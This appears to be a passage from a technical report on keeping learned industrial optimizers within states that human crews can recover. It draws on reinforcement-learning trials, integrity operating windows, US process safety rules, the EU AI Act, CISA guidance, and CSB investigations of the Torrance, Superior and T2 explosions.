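In three tests at the Nanning power station, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.31, 0.48 and 0.52 percentage points within about an hour. In three tests at Langfang, the maximum gains were 0.51, 0.56 and 0.65 points. In the best of these, efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 percent while nitrogen oxides fell from 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a lasting gain of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

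The tests lasted only one to two hours, and each compared the highest efficiency reached with the starting value, without a parallel unit as a control. Operators could follow the recommendations, and efficiency rose while they did, but the tests are weak evidence for the annual saving. Making the changes themselves probably helps operators keep some of their feel for the boiler, but copying a recommended valve position is much easier than working out the right one when the recommendations stop.

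### Cooling a data centre with narrow records

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let a learned controller directly operate the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. They had 20 months of records for one room and 15 for the other, about 180,000 and 140,000 samples at five-minute intervals. The records covered only a narrow range of behaviour because conventional controllers had been running the units.

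To predict beyond the records, the researchers built physical knowledge into the model. A graph specified which sensors and cooling units affect each other. They also trained one model to predict how the room changes over the next step and another to predict the same change in reverse. The two predictions should be equal and opposite, and the learning algorithm penalized actions for which they were not. Another penalty kept the controller's actions close to the recorded ones. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes extending narrow data by simulating conditions that the data centres have not yet experienced.

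The data centre's operator at first let the optimizer control only four cooling units in each room, out of 11 in one and 10 in the other. After successful trials, the operator allowed it six and then all of them. Relative to the servers' consumption, the cooling units used 14 to 21 percent less energy than under the conventional controllers. In more than 2,000 hours of operation, the temperature in the cold aisles, where servers draw in air, never exceeded its limit.

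*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms in this field, but these trials ran much longer than the DeepThermal tests. The researchers compared the two controllers on different days, though they chose periods with similar server loads. Starting with four units limited the possible damage because ordinary controllers still ran most of the cooling, but that protection ended when the learned controller took over every unit. The trials measured energy and temperature, but not how well the staff could have taken over.

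The researchers also compared methods on a small test system with 22 servers. Their method never exceeded the temperature limit, but two of the alternatives controlled temperature poorly. One was conservative Q-learning, an offline method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. A method designed to be cautious about missing data therefore won't necessarily keep the plant within its limits.

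### Letting users choose the distance from past behaviour

Engineers usually have to decide before deployment how closely an offline controller should follow the old one. This choice is hard because a controller's performance is difficult to judge from records alone. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes such evaluation as underexplored in process engineering. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) instead let the user adjust this choice while the controller is running.

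The setting is a number λ between 0 and 1. The researchers first train a model that imitates past behaviour and several models that predict the plant's response. The new controller then practises on these predictions with many values of λ, and maximizes

λ × predicted reward − (1 − λ) × squared distance from the imitated action

At λ = 0 the optimizer imitates the plant's past operation, and at λ = 1 it pursues only the reward. It uses the lowest reward predicted by any of the models. Swazinna and colleagues recommend starting at zero and raising λ in small steps for as long as the user is comfortable. If performance drops, the user can immediately return to the last good value without retraining.

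The researchers tested the method on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial system with delayed effects and hidden variables. Performance usually rose to a single peak as λ increased and then fell, which makes the best setting easy to find. On 13 datasets, the best setting matched or beat the leading existing methods. The researchers also worked through a cautious rule for three of the datasets, raising λ by 0.05 at a time and stopping at the first drop in performance. The rule reached λ = 1 on a dataset with 40 percent random actions but stopped at 0.2 on one with no random actions. It can therefore stop early when the records are narrow, but it responds only to performance, which could keep improving after the plant has reached a state from which the crew could not recover it.

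The method also measures distance between actions, and small differences in action can add up to a large difference in state. Suppose operators hold a tank level steady by matching the outflow to an inflow of 50 cubic metres per hour. If the controller sets the outflow to 49.5, its action differs by only 1 percent, but the tank gains 12 cubic metres a day. Swazinna and colleagues found a related problem in training, where the simulated plant drifted into states that were not in the data even when the new controller closely followed the imitated one. They added a penalty at λ = 0 for departing from the recorded actions. This helps the controller reproduce past behaviour but does not limit the states it can reach at higher values of λ.

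They also mention that records from several human operators may be hard to imitate. If half the operators open a valve to 20 percent in the same situation and half open it to 80 percent, a model trained to minimize squared error will learn to open it to 50 percent, which none of them ever did. So even with λ = 0, its behavior would not be familiar to any of them.

### Learning within an operating recipe

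Many batch reactors follow a recipe, a sequence of steps such as raising the feed at a set rate until the reactor reaches a set mass. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept the recipe's structure and let the learning system change only its numbers. The recipe for their simulated polymerization reactor had three phases and 14 parameters, including feed rates, temperature setpoints and the tuning of the temperature controller. The learning system chose the parameters for each phase based on the reactor's state at the time, and ordinary PID controllers then carried out the phase.

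The researchers tested the learned recipes on 50 batches with different starting conditions. The recipes broke no constraints and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a reasonable fixed recipe. For comparison, the researchers trained 288 controllers that adjusted the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 of these completed every batch, and the best one still broke a constraint in 1.54 percent of the recorded states. A predictive controller with an exact model was faster than the learned recipes, but such a model is rarely available for a real plant.

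A learned recipe helps a crew because operators can read the next steps in advance and, if the learning system stops, carry on with the last recipe or return to the standard one. Brandner and Lucia expect recipes to be safe within a range of parameters that experts have certified. However, certifying each parameter separately would again allow unseen combinations, such as a fast feed with a weakly tuned temperature controller. A recipe that operators understand can still take the reactor to a state that no operator has handled.

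### Why plenty of data can mean little practice

Suppose a plant has spent 0.1 percent of the past five years in a certain state. That is about 44 hours, or 2,628 one-minute records, which may be enough to fit a useful model of the plant there. (Chan and colleagues trained their start-up controllers on about 20,000 records in total.)

Each crew has much less experience than this. If the control loops were in manual 2 percent of that time, operators controlled the plant by hand for about 53 minutes. Divided equally among five crews, that is about ten minutes per crew in five years.

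The crews are also unlikely to have shared this practice equally. The 53 minutes may have come from a single incident, in which case only one of the five crews had any practice. If a fifth of the operators leave each year, only about 41 percent of those present at an incident four years ago still work at the plant. A model can keep using a four-year-old record as long as the equipment has not changed much, but a new operator benefits from a colleague's experience only if someone passes it on.

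The model may also have less information than the number of records suggests. If the plant takes four hours to settle after a change, 44 hours of records contain at most about 11 complete responses. These may be enough to estimate how quickly a temperature rises, but an engineer could learn almost nothing from them about whether people would notice the rise and choose the right valve.

### Records that would track familiarity better

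Plants could measure familiarity more directly by combining data that many already collect:

- **Manual control.** The historian can store whether each loop is in automatic or manual, along with every change an operator makes. The number of changes matters as well as the hours, because a loop may sit in manual for a week with a broken sensor while nobody touches it.
- **Crew rosters.** Matching shift records to the historian's timestamps would show who was on duty and, if operators log in individually, who made each change.
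- **Recoveries.** For each upset, the plant could record where it started, what failed, which crew responded and whether they reached a safe state without a trip. It would have to include failures, because a list of successes alone would make every crew look reliable.
- **Recency.** Older experience should count for less. If its value halved every year, ten minutes of practice from three years ago would count as just over one minute. The right rate of decline has to come from observation, and it probably differs between simple and complex tasks.

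An engineer could then require two separate approvals for each region of the operating space, one for the model's data and one for the crew's experience. If only the crew's experience is insufficient, the crew can train for that region before the optimizer runs there. Operators could collect missing data by running the plant themselves in regions where they have enough experience.

Recovery records alone will rarely prove much. To be 95 percent confident that a crew succeeds at least nine times in ten, a plant would need 29 successful recoveries without a failure, all from similar states and faults. Few plants would accept that many upsets. Managers could also misuse the records to rank operators, giving them a reason to avoid taking manual control. Using the records only to plan training would reduce that risk.

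### Errors in both directions

The one-variable reactor shows that operators may be unable to recover a plant from states that its records cover well. Suppose the reactor's automatic controller has kept the temperature between 1 and 6 K above normal for five years, with plenty of records throughout that range. If the controller fails and heating and cooling drop to zero, a crew that needs ten minutes to start full cooling can recover the reactor only if its temperature was within 3.7 K of normal when the controller failed.

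A limit based on the records would let the optimizer run at 6 K, from which the reactor passes the point of no return in about five minutes. This crew could not recover the reactor from 46 percent of the recorded range. These states look safe in the historian because the automatic controller has always worked there.

The same limit would keep the optimizer out of every state from 3.7 K below normal to 1 K above, although the crew could recover the reactor from all of them. These states make up 64 percent of the crew-recoverable region. There are no records of them because nobody had a reason to run the reactor at those temperatures.

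Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors, because the density of the records measures neither how fast the temperature rises nor how long the crew takes to respond. A looser limit would admit more of the recoverable states below 1 K, but it might also admit states above 6 K. A stricter limit would shrink the permitted range around the temperature where the reactor has run most often, and if that is 5 K, the remaining states could all be unrecoverable.

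Experienced operators can help interpret the gaps. They may know that crews avoid one compressor speed because of vibration, and have never used another only because production never required it. The historian has no data for either speed. For states that nobody can explain, staff would need to test whether a crew can recover the plant. Testing some states with many records and some with none could show whether limits based on the records allow unrecoverable states or exclude recoverable ones.

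## Standards and law: safe operating limits and integrity operating windows

A plant has a list of limits before anyone installs an optimizer, and engineers can use those limits as the optimizer's constraints. Most of them protect equipment, and an optimizer can stay within all of them while holding the plant in a state from which its operators could not recover it.

### From the target range to the design limit

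Plants set nested limits so that the response becomes more drastic as a variable moves further from normal. For a vessel that normally runs at 7 to 8 bar, the limits might be as follows.

| Pressure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 bar | Target range | Ordinary control |
| 8.5 bar | Standard limit | Staff bring the pressure back within an agreed time |
| 9 bar | Critical limit | The operator acts at once |
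| 9.5 bar | Trip point | The shutdown system acts without the operator |
| 10 bar | Design limit | None planned, as the earlier responses should keep the pressure below this |

*Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) describes the inner limits as coloured zones. In the green zone, equipment should reach its design life. In the yellow zone, it may wear out early, but there is no immediate danger. The orange zone marks the safe operating limit, where operators must return the equipment to normal immediately and engineers should check whether it is still fit for service. Names vary, and *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* (Davis) notes that some companies call a critical limit a "safe operating limit" and a standard one a "reliability limit".

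If higher pressure is more profitable and the constraint is set at the critical limit, the optimizer will hold the vessel just below 9 bar, where a small disturbance requires the operator to act immediately.

### How engineers set an integrity operating window

Integrity operating windows are limits that protect equipment from unexpected damage. The usual guide to them is *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), the second edition of the American Petroleum Institute's (API) Recommended Practice 584. It divides the limits into three classes. The time scales below come from the trade publisher Inspectioneering, and the examples come from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020).

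| Class | Damage if exceeded | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Within hours to days | Operator acts immediately | Acidic water at the top of a crude-oil distillation tower |
| Standard | Within weeks to months, or by the next major maintenance stop | Operators and specialists plan a correction | More sulphur in the feed, which speeds up corrosion above 260 °C |
| Informational | Long-term | Specialists follow the trend; operators usually do nothing | Nitrogen in the feed, which can lead to salts that pit the metal |

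For the acidic water, the suggested response is to check that the pump supplying neutralizer is working, then add more neutralizer or wash water.

Davis describes how a team sets the limits. Engineers who know the process, its corrosion and its materials first list everything that could damage the equipment. For the tubes of a fired heater, Inspectioneering's *Thermal Fatigue* (2020) lists several causes, including oxidation, fuel-ash corrosion and creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. The team then ranks each failure by likelihood and consequence, and checks that instruments and alarms would show when a variable passes its limit. A high-risk failure generally calls for a critical limit, a medium-risk one for a standard limit and a low-risk one for an informational limit. The team writes down how to respond when each limit is passed, trains the staff, builds the limits into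 the plant's maintenance and data systems, and reviews them periodically.

The Hendrix Group's *Integrity Operating Windows (IOW)* gives the example of a furnace tube designed for 775 °F (413 °C). Its limit is the same temperature, because at 800 °F (427 °C) the tube would wear out sooner. The Larson-Miller relation, a standard formula for creep, gives a rough idea of how much sooner:

T(20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

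Here T is the metal temperature in kelvin, t is the time to rupture in hours, and the constant depends on the steel and the stress. Suppose the tube would last 100,000 hours at 413 °C.

| Tube temperature | Time to rupture |
|---|---|
| 413 °C | 11 years |
| 427 °C | 3.6 years |
| 480 °C | 25 days |
| 510 °C | 3 days |
| 540 °C | 12 hours |

All these times depend on one assumed value, so a real tube could last much longer or fail much sooner. A team using this table might set the standard limit at 413 °C. A month at 427 °C would use about 2 percent of the tube's life, which leaves time to plan a correction. The team might set the critical limit at 510 °C, where the tube would rupture in three days. The standard limit here is the tube's design temperature, so the order of limits in the vessel example does not apply to every variable.

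### What US law requires

US law requires hazardous plants to have safe limits. The process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), applies to processes with at least a threshold quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. With some exceptions, it also applies to processes with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. One exception is hydrocarbon fuel that a workplace only burns for its own use, so a boiler house may fall outside the rule.

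The employer must record "safe upper and lower limits for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions" and evaluate the consequences of deviations. The rule gives no values for these limits. OSHA is responsible for this rule and the matching rule for construction. In an appendix to the construction rule, it describes the employer's process limits as the point beyond which conditions count as an upset.

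The employer must also write operating procedures with steps for each phase:

- initial start-up
- normal operations
- temporary operations
- emergency shutdown, including when it is necessary and which qualified operators are responsible for it
- emergency operations
- normal shutdown
- start-up after a major maintenance stop or an emergency shutdown

The procedures must state the consequences of deviating from the operating limits and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. The rule lists the phases and the limits separately, so it does not expressly require different limits for each phase. But limits written for normal running may be of little use in a temporary state. The Torrance refinery in California had no limits for the standby state that preceded its 2015 explosion. Running a plant by hand after its optimizer has stopped could reasonably count as a temporary operation, with its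 own procedure.

The rule also requires the hazard analysis to consider human factors and what happens when controls fail, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years. Employers must train operators in emergency operations, give refresher training at least every three years, and record how they checked that operators understood it. But the rule doesn't expressly require anyone to time a recovery or show that a crew can complete one.

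An optimizer may also start running without a pre-startup safety review. For an existing plant, the rule requires this review only if a modification is significant enough to change the recorded safety information. Software that stays within the recorded limits might not require such a change, although management of change, the formal review of plant modifications, could still apply.

### Whether the crew has time to act

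Setting a critical limit assumes that someone still has time to act after the plant passes it. API's classes reflect how quickly the equipment suffers damage, but process conditions can change much faster. The furnace tube would survive for three days at 510 °C. Suppose the heater trips at 540 °C. If a badly adjusted burner warms the tube by 1 °C per minute, the crew has half an hour after the critical alarm at 510 °C to find the cause and reduce the firing. They have two minutes if the flow through the tube fails and it warms by 15 °C per minute.

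These limits help operators when there is enough time to respond. In a well-run plant, each critical limit has an alarm and a written response that the operators have learned. AIChE also recommends logging what operators actually did each time a variable passed its limit. These logs would supply some of the recovery records that a plant's data historian lacks. But Hall has found that plants often define their operating windows without setting up a full programme to manage them.

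Engineers also set the limits on the assumption that the plant will run much as it has before. AIChE explains that inspection plans rest on assumed operating conditions, and that the windows are meant to keep those assumptions valid. But wear can change a lot within a window. Suppose operators kept the furnace tube at about 400 °C, where the creep formula gives a life of roughly 300,000 hours. If a hotter furnace earns more, an optimizer will hold the tube at 413 °C all year. The tube then loses 8.8 percent of its life each year instead of 2.9 percent, without exceeding its limit. Damage within the window should be predictable, as Inspectioneering points out, but it isn't necessarily slow. If engineers chose the inspection interval for 400 °C, it may now be about three times too long.

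Some windows depend on laboratory samples. AIChE describes refineries taking these samples weekly for some variables and daily for others. An optimizer that changes the operating point every hour makes 168 changes between weekly samples, and a person watching the control-room screens would not know whether one of those changes had made a stream corrosive.

### A corner where every limit is met

Most limits apply to one variable at a time. Together they form a box, and the most profitable point is often in one of its corners. Engineers can guard against some combinations of values that damage equipment by limiting a calculated quantity. For example, ammonia and hydrogen sulphide can combine into ammonium bisulphide, which corrodes refinery equipment. A limit on the calculated concentration of this salt covers cases that separate limits on the two gases would miss.

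In the one-variable reactor, a corner can leave the crew too little time even if each limit looks cautious. Suppose the reactor may run at up to 2 K above its normal temperature, with the feed rate up to 10 percent above normal and cooling water at up to 30 °C. At the highest feed rate, the growth rate a rises from 0.1 to 0.13 per minute. With the warmest water, the maximum cooling U falls from 1 to 0.75 K per minute. If the automatic controller fails at 2 K above normal, and heating and cooling drop to zero, the time before full cooling is no longer enough is

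(1/a) ln(U/2a)

| Conditions at 2 K above normal | Time left to start full cooling |
|---|---|
| Normal feed, normal water | 16.1 minutes |
| Highest feed, normal water | 10.4 minutes |
| Normal feed, warmest water | 13.2 minutes |
| Highest feed, warmest water | 8.1 minutes |

A crew that needs ten minutes can recover the reactor in every case except the last, even though all three variables are within their limits in that case too. Checking the limits two at a time would not reveal the problem, because the crew can still recover the reactor with any two variables at their maximum if the third is normal. The operators would also notice nothing unusual before the failure, because holding the reactor at 2 K takes only about a third of the available cooling, even with all three variables at their maximum.

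Engineers could exclude this corner by setting a limit on the time left. If the optimizer always had to leave at least ten minutes, it could use the highest feed rate or the warmest water at 2 K, but not both. Setting such a limit would require a good model of the reactor and a measured response time for the crew, and Davis's procedure has no step for measuring that time.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, broadly requires that people be able to supervise these systems and override or stop them.

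This duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission, most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them and was in force by late July 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA. Those for systems built into products, or serving as safety components of products, apply from 2 August 2028.

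The AI Act's high-risk category covers uses listed in the Act and systems that fall under certain product-safety laws. A learned optimizer that only looks for cheaper setpoints, in a plant where a separate system handles shutdown, may belong to neither group. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* explains that, with limited exceptions, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If engineers retrain an optimizer every few months, it may be hard to say when its design has changed that much.

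Even where Article 14 applies, it covers control over the AI system and does not require the plant to stay in states from which people can recover it. An operator might be able to stop the optimizer at any moment and still have a reactor that will be beyond recovery in eight minutes.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Guidance written for industrial plants is more relevant to this problem. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published voluntary guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

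The agencies' guidance recommends failsafe mechanisms that "revert to traditional automation or manual" operation, and thresholds for switching back. It says owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Owners should also include the AI system's possible failures, and ways to bypass it, in their safety procedures. The agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and recommend training them to check its output against other sensors.

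None of this requires owners to establish which states a crew could take over from. The guidance mentions a "known good state", but for judging when to carry out maintenance or restore a system from backup. It also recommends safe operating bounds, mainly to detect drift in the model, harmful changes to it and security problems. Both of its worked examples are about predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a machine will need service but does not control the process.

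Human approval of each move would not close this gap, because small changes that each look reasonable can add up to a state in which the crew has never run the plant.

The thresholds for switching back have a similar weakness. CISA suggests switching when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety thresholds, but an optimizer may perform well until the moment its server fails. The crew would take over without warning, at the operating point the optimizer had set. To protect them, the threshold would have to depend on the plant's state. For example, the plant could switch to the older controller whenever the time left to start full cooling falls below ten minutes.

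## Accident investigations: standby and shutdown states that were not safe

The explosions at T2 Laboratories in 2007, the Torrance refinery in 2015 and the Superior refinery in 2018 are relevant to confining a learned optimizer, although none of the three plants was running one. Every plan for recovering a plant ends in a safe state. Keeping an optimizer where operators can still reach that state doesn't protect anyone if no one has defined it, if operators can't tell whether the plant is in it, or if the equipment can no longer maintain it.

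The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated all three. It is an independent federal agency that looks for causes and makes recommendations, but does not regulate companies.

### How a catalytic cracker keeps air and fuel apart

Two of the explosions happened in fluid catalytic crackers, which break heavy oil into smaller molecules, mainly for gasoline. In the reactor, hot powdered catalyst vaporizes and cracks the oil, and solid carbon builds up on the powder. The powder then flows to a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns off the carbon. Pipes therefore connect the reactor, which is full of flammable vapour, to the regenerator, which is supplied with air. A slide valve in each pipe controls the flow of catalyst.

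Vapour from the reactor goes to a distillation column called the main column. At Torrance, in California, gas from the regenerator went through an expander, a turbine that helped drive the air blower, and then through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates that spark in normal use.

CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes the unit's standby state, which ExxonMobil called Safe Park. To reach it, the control system closes both slide valves, stops the oil feed, shuts down the blower and the expander, and injects steam into the reactor. Hydrocarbons keep circulating in the main column, and the precipitator, which produces sparks, stays on. Two barriers keep the hydrocarbons away from the sparks. Catalyst piles up on the closed valves and plugs the pipes, and the steam holds the reactor at a higher pressure than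 the main column so vapour can't flow back.

### Two days in Safe Park

On 16 February 2015, vibration in the expander reached its limit at 12:50 pm, and the control system put the unit into Safe Park. The valve below the reactor closed, but it was too worn to seal. Within nine minutes, the catalyst in the reactor had drained below the lowest level sensor, so the unit had probably lost one of its two barriers almost two days before the explosion.

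After operators tried and failed four times to restart the expander, managers decided to have workers inspect the inside of it while the unit stayed in Safe Park. The refinery's rules for isolating equipment did not allow this, so the managers reused a variance, an approved exception to the rules, from a similar job in 2012. On Tuesday, workers began to open the pipe at the expander's outlet to insert a metal plate that would seal it. By Wednesday morning, steam from the reactor was leaking through the worn valve and out of the opening, so they could not safely fit the plate.

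A supervisor told the control-room operator to reduce the steam. By 7:16 am, the largest steam flow had fallen from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds per hour. The pressure in the reactor was now too low to keep out hydrocarbon vapour from the main column, and the vapour flowed backwards through the reactor, the worn valve and the regenerator towards the precipitator.

At 8:07, a maintenance supervisor's personal gas monitor detected hydrogen sulphide, which the unit's hydrocarbons contain, but work continued. At about 8:40, several workers' monitors sounded and operators began to clear the area. They also raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds per hour, but the vapour had already reached the air side. The precipitator exploded at 8:48. Four contract workers were hurt while fleeing, and a large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

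### Steam flow and valve position as stand-ins

ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for operating the unit while it was there. The law already required such a procedure, and California's workplace regulator later proposed a $7,200 fine for the omission. Without it, staff had no limits at which they had to shut the unit down. They judged both barriers by indirect signs.

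| Barrier | What staff relied on | What would have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst plug | The valve was in its closed position | Catalyst level above the valve, or the pressure difference it creates |
| Higher pressure in the reactor | At least 2,000 pounds of steam per hour | Pressure difference between the reactor and the main column |

Steam flow is a poor guide to this pressure difference, which also depends on how much steam leaks out and on the pressure in the main column. Since 2012, the valve's leak had worsened and the column's pressure had risen from about 4 to between 9 and 10 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric. (One bar is 14.5 psi.) The pressure rose because a leaking heat exchanger let light naphtha into hot oil, where it vaporized. ExxonMobil had planned to clean and inspect the exchanger in 2013 but could not isolate it, and had postponed the work until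 June 2015. The company's analysts had foreseen such a leak but listed only a minor economic consequence.

CSB acknowledged that an ordinary hazard analysis could easily miss this way of raising the column's pressure. This is a strong reason to measure the pressure difference directly, because a low reading would have warned the crew whatever the cause. The control system could also have used the measurement to adjust the steam automatically.

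The control-room display showed no catalyst in the reactor, but a catalyst plug could still have been in the pipe underneath. In 2012 the level had also dropped below the sensors, after 20 minutes, while enough catalyst remained in the pipe to form a plug. Another instrument, which measured the pressure just above the closed valve relative to the regenerator, could show whether the plug was there. In 2012 its reading was about 5 psi higher than the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, and engineers correctly took the extra 5 psi as the weight of the plug. In 2015 there was no extra pressure, but refinery managers did not check this reading.

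The crew could have discovered that the first barrier was missing, but they had no instrument that would directly warn them if the second barrier, the steam, failed. Because of how the main column's pressure sensors were set up, the crew could not tell whether the reactor or the column had the higher pressure.

### The precedent from 2012

The variance's minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds per hour was not based on a calculation. The 2012 job had succeeded with a flow of about 7,000, so it was no evidence that 2,000 would be enough. CSB could not establish from the old data whether even that flow had kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the column. The job's success may have depended entirely on the catalyst plug.

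In 2015, one manager asked five others separately to approve the variance, and none of them checked whether the unit was in the same condition as before. An operator who saw the steam figure asked a supervisor, "Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?" The supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

The two standby periods were almost identical in steam flow and valve position. Any limit based on operating records carries the risk that a state will appear to have a successful precedent because the records leave out the variable that made the earlier occasion safe.

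### A closed valve with a hole in it

When investigators opened the valve, they found that about 16 square inches (100 square centimetres) of it had worn away. During normal operation the valve is partly open, and abrasive catalyst flows through it continuously. ExxonMobil had estimated the valve's reliability by assuming four to five years between major maintenance stops, but it had been in service for six. The company periodically tested the valve by closing it partway while the unit ran, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal.

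The unit had thus become less able to hold its standby state over years of normal running, and nothing had alerted the crew. An optimizer could speed up such a decline, for example by sending more catalyst through the valve. Some refineries have a second slide valve that they close only in standby, so it avoids most of this wear.

A safety filter could have missed the problem. If its model assumed that a closed valve seals, every simulated path into Safe Park would have ended successfully. A safe-park point calculated with the same model would have had the same weakness. Engineers could require measured evidence of both barriers before counting the unit as safely parked. They could also bar the optimizer from running near its limits when equipment needed for standby is overdue for inspection.

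### When the way back closed at Torrance

Managers knew on Wednesday morning that the valve leaked. One wrote in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The CSB gives four reasons why they still did not shut the unit down. Restarting from Safe Park was faster than from a full shutdown. Managers believed that a full shutdown could expose workers to greater hazards. Nobody had analysed the danger of relying on steam alone, and no procedure required a shutdown when the catalyst plug was missing.

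The crew could still have shut the unit down before they cut the steam. After that, adding steam could stop further backflow but could not remove the vapour that had already passed the valve. The investigation does not establish when recovery became impossible. The first gas alarm came 41 minutes before the explosion, and the evacuation came about eight minutes before it. Switching off the precipitator at the first alarm might not have prevented the explosion, because ignition sources can persist inside a precipitator for hours, according to sources CSB consulted.

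The precipitator's automatic protection did not work in standby either. It relied on detecting carbon monoxide, because ExxonMobil's staff expected any stray hydrocarbons to burn partially in the regenerator and produce some. In Safe Park, the regenerator was too cool for this to happen. A trip designed for normal running may therefore fail in the state that operators fall back on.

ExxonMobil later introduced Safe Park procedures and strengthened its emergency shutdown procedures, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021). CSB accepted this based on the company's documents.

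### Superior: a procedure with the pressures reversed

Two vessels exploded during a planned shutdown at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, on 26 April 2018. Workers had stopped the cracker's feed at 5:40 am, according to CSB's *Factual Investigative Update*, and the vessels exploded at 9:58. The explosion injured 36 people and caused about $550 million in damage.

During a shutdown at the Husky Superior refinery, air flowed into the hydrocarbon side of the unit. The company that licensed the design had always advised keeping the reactor at a higher pressure than the regenerator during shutdowns, but the refinery's procedure required the opposite, according to CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022). Air passed through a worn slide valve into the reactor, then through the main column to the equipment that separates light gases. The crew did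 not maintain a steam barrier or properly flush oxygen out of the column with another gas. Oxygen accumulated and reacted with deposits that ignite in air, setting off the explosion.

At Torrance, staff had aimed for the right pressure difference but could not measure it. At Superior, measuring it directly would not have helped by itself, because operators who followed the procedure would have seen the regenerator at the higher pressure and concluded that nothing was wrong. The crew also closed the slide valve correctly. Until the gas mixture became flammable, they could presumably have restored the barrier with steam and flushed out the oxygen, but their training gave them no reason to try. They lost that chance at some point in the four hours and 18 minutes after they stopped the feed, with no clear sign that they had.

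The refinery's operations department recertified its procedures every year, but for at least 25 years no process engineer, licensor or outside consultant had done a technical review of the cracker's procedures. A recent change meant to reduce venting to the atmosphere had made a build-up of oxygen more likely.

A second *Factual Investigative Update* from CSB found that hazard analyses at both refineries had considered a failed slide valve but had listed ineffective safeguards. Husky had considered only a valve that failed open, not one that leaked when closed, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Ineffective’ Safeguard Cited in Husky Oil Refinery Blast in Wisconsin* (2018). The wear at Superior was not abnormal, according to CSB's *Husky Investigation Update*. Anyone planning a standby or shutdown should therefore expect a valve near the end of its service period to leak.

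CSB had published its Torrance findings less than a year before the accident at Superior. Staff at Superior knew that hydrocarbons had entered the air side at Torrance, but did not realize that air could also flow into the hydrocarbon side. Switching off the precipitator, the most obvious precaution to copy, would not have prevented the accident because Superior's was already off.

### T2: nowhere to retreat when cooling failed

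T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive in batches. In the first step, an operator heated sodium metal with other chemicals until the sodium melted and reacted, which released more heat. The operator normally turned off the heating at about 149 °C and started cooling at about 182 °C by injecting water into a jacket around the reactor.

CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reports that, in tests of T2's recipe, the sodium and the solvent began a second, much more violent reaction above 199 °C. Normal cooling began only 17 °C below that temperature. The owners were probably unaware of the second reaction, and their laboratory tests had never gone above 193 °C.

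On 19 December 2007, the operator could see the temperature and pressure on a screen and recognized a cooling problem. At 1:23 pm, a colleague called the two owners for help. One of them went to the control room and then to the reactor, told an employee that he expected a fire, and motioned people away. The reactor exploded at 1:33 pm, killing the owner and three others and injuring 32 people.

The crew had few options. T2's earlier procedures had told operators to fully open the water valve and a manual bypass if cooling failed, but the version in use did not say what to do. Opening the bypass might have helped if the water valve had stuck shut, but probably not if the supply pipe was blocked. CSB could not determine which part had failed. The operator could not immediately use the site's backup water source.

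By the time the second reaction began, operators could no longer recover the reactor. In the tests, that reaction raised the temperature by 1,300 °C per minute. T2's reactor had a rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure, set at 400 psi, well below the vessel's rated 600 psi. CSB concluded that a relief device with this setting, whatever its size, was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had started. A setting of 75 psi would probably have let the reactor vent during the first reaction, while boiling solvent could still carry away the heat.

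### Why accidents cannot give a recovery rate

The Torrance accident alone is enough to disprove the claim that a plant on standby is safe by default. Accident investigations also uncover mechanisms that a model or hazard analysis would probably omit, such as a heat exchanger leak that weakens a steam barrier elsewhere in the unit.

We cannot tell from accident investigations how often crews fail, because nobody counted the runaway reactions that operators stopped in time. CSB counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, and 35 percent of them, or about 58, were runaways. Operators recovered from about 90 percent of runaways if there were 600 in all, and from 99.9 percent if there were 60,000.

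Three of the first ten batches at T2 overheated unexpectedly, one of them in an uncontrolled reaction, without destroying the plant. A cooling valve also failed during operation at least once after 2006. Even at T2, the count of such incidents is incomplete, because the final fire destroyed the records of later batches and the operator who could have described the last batch died.

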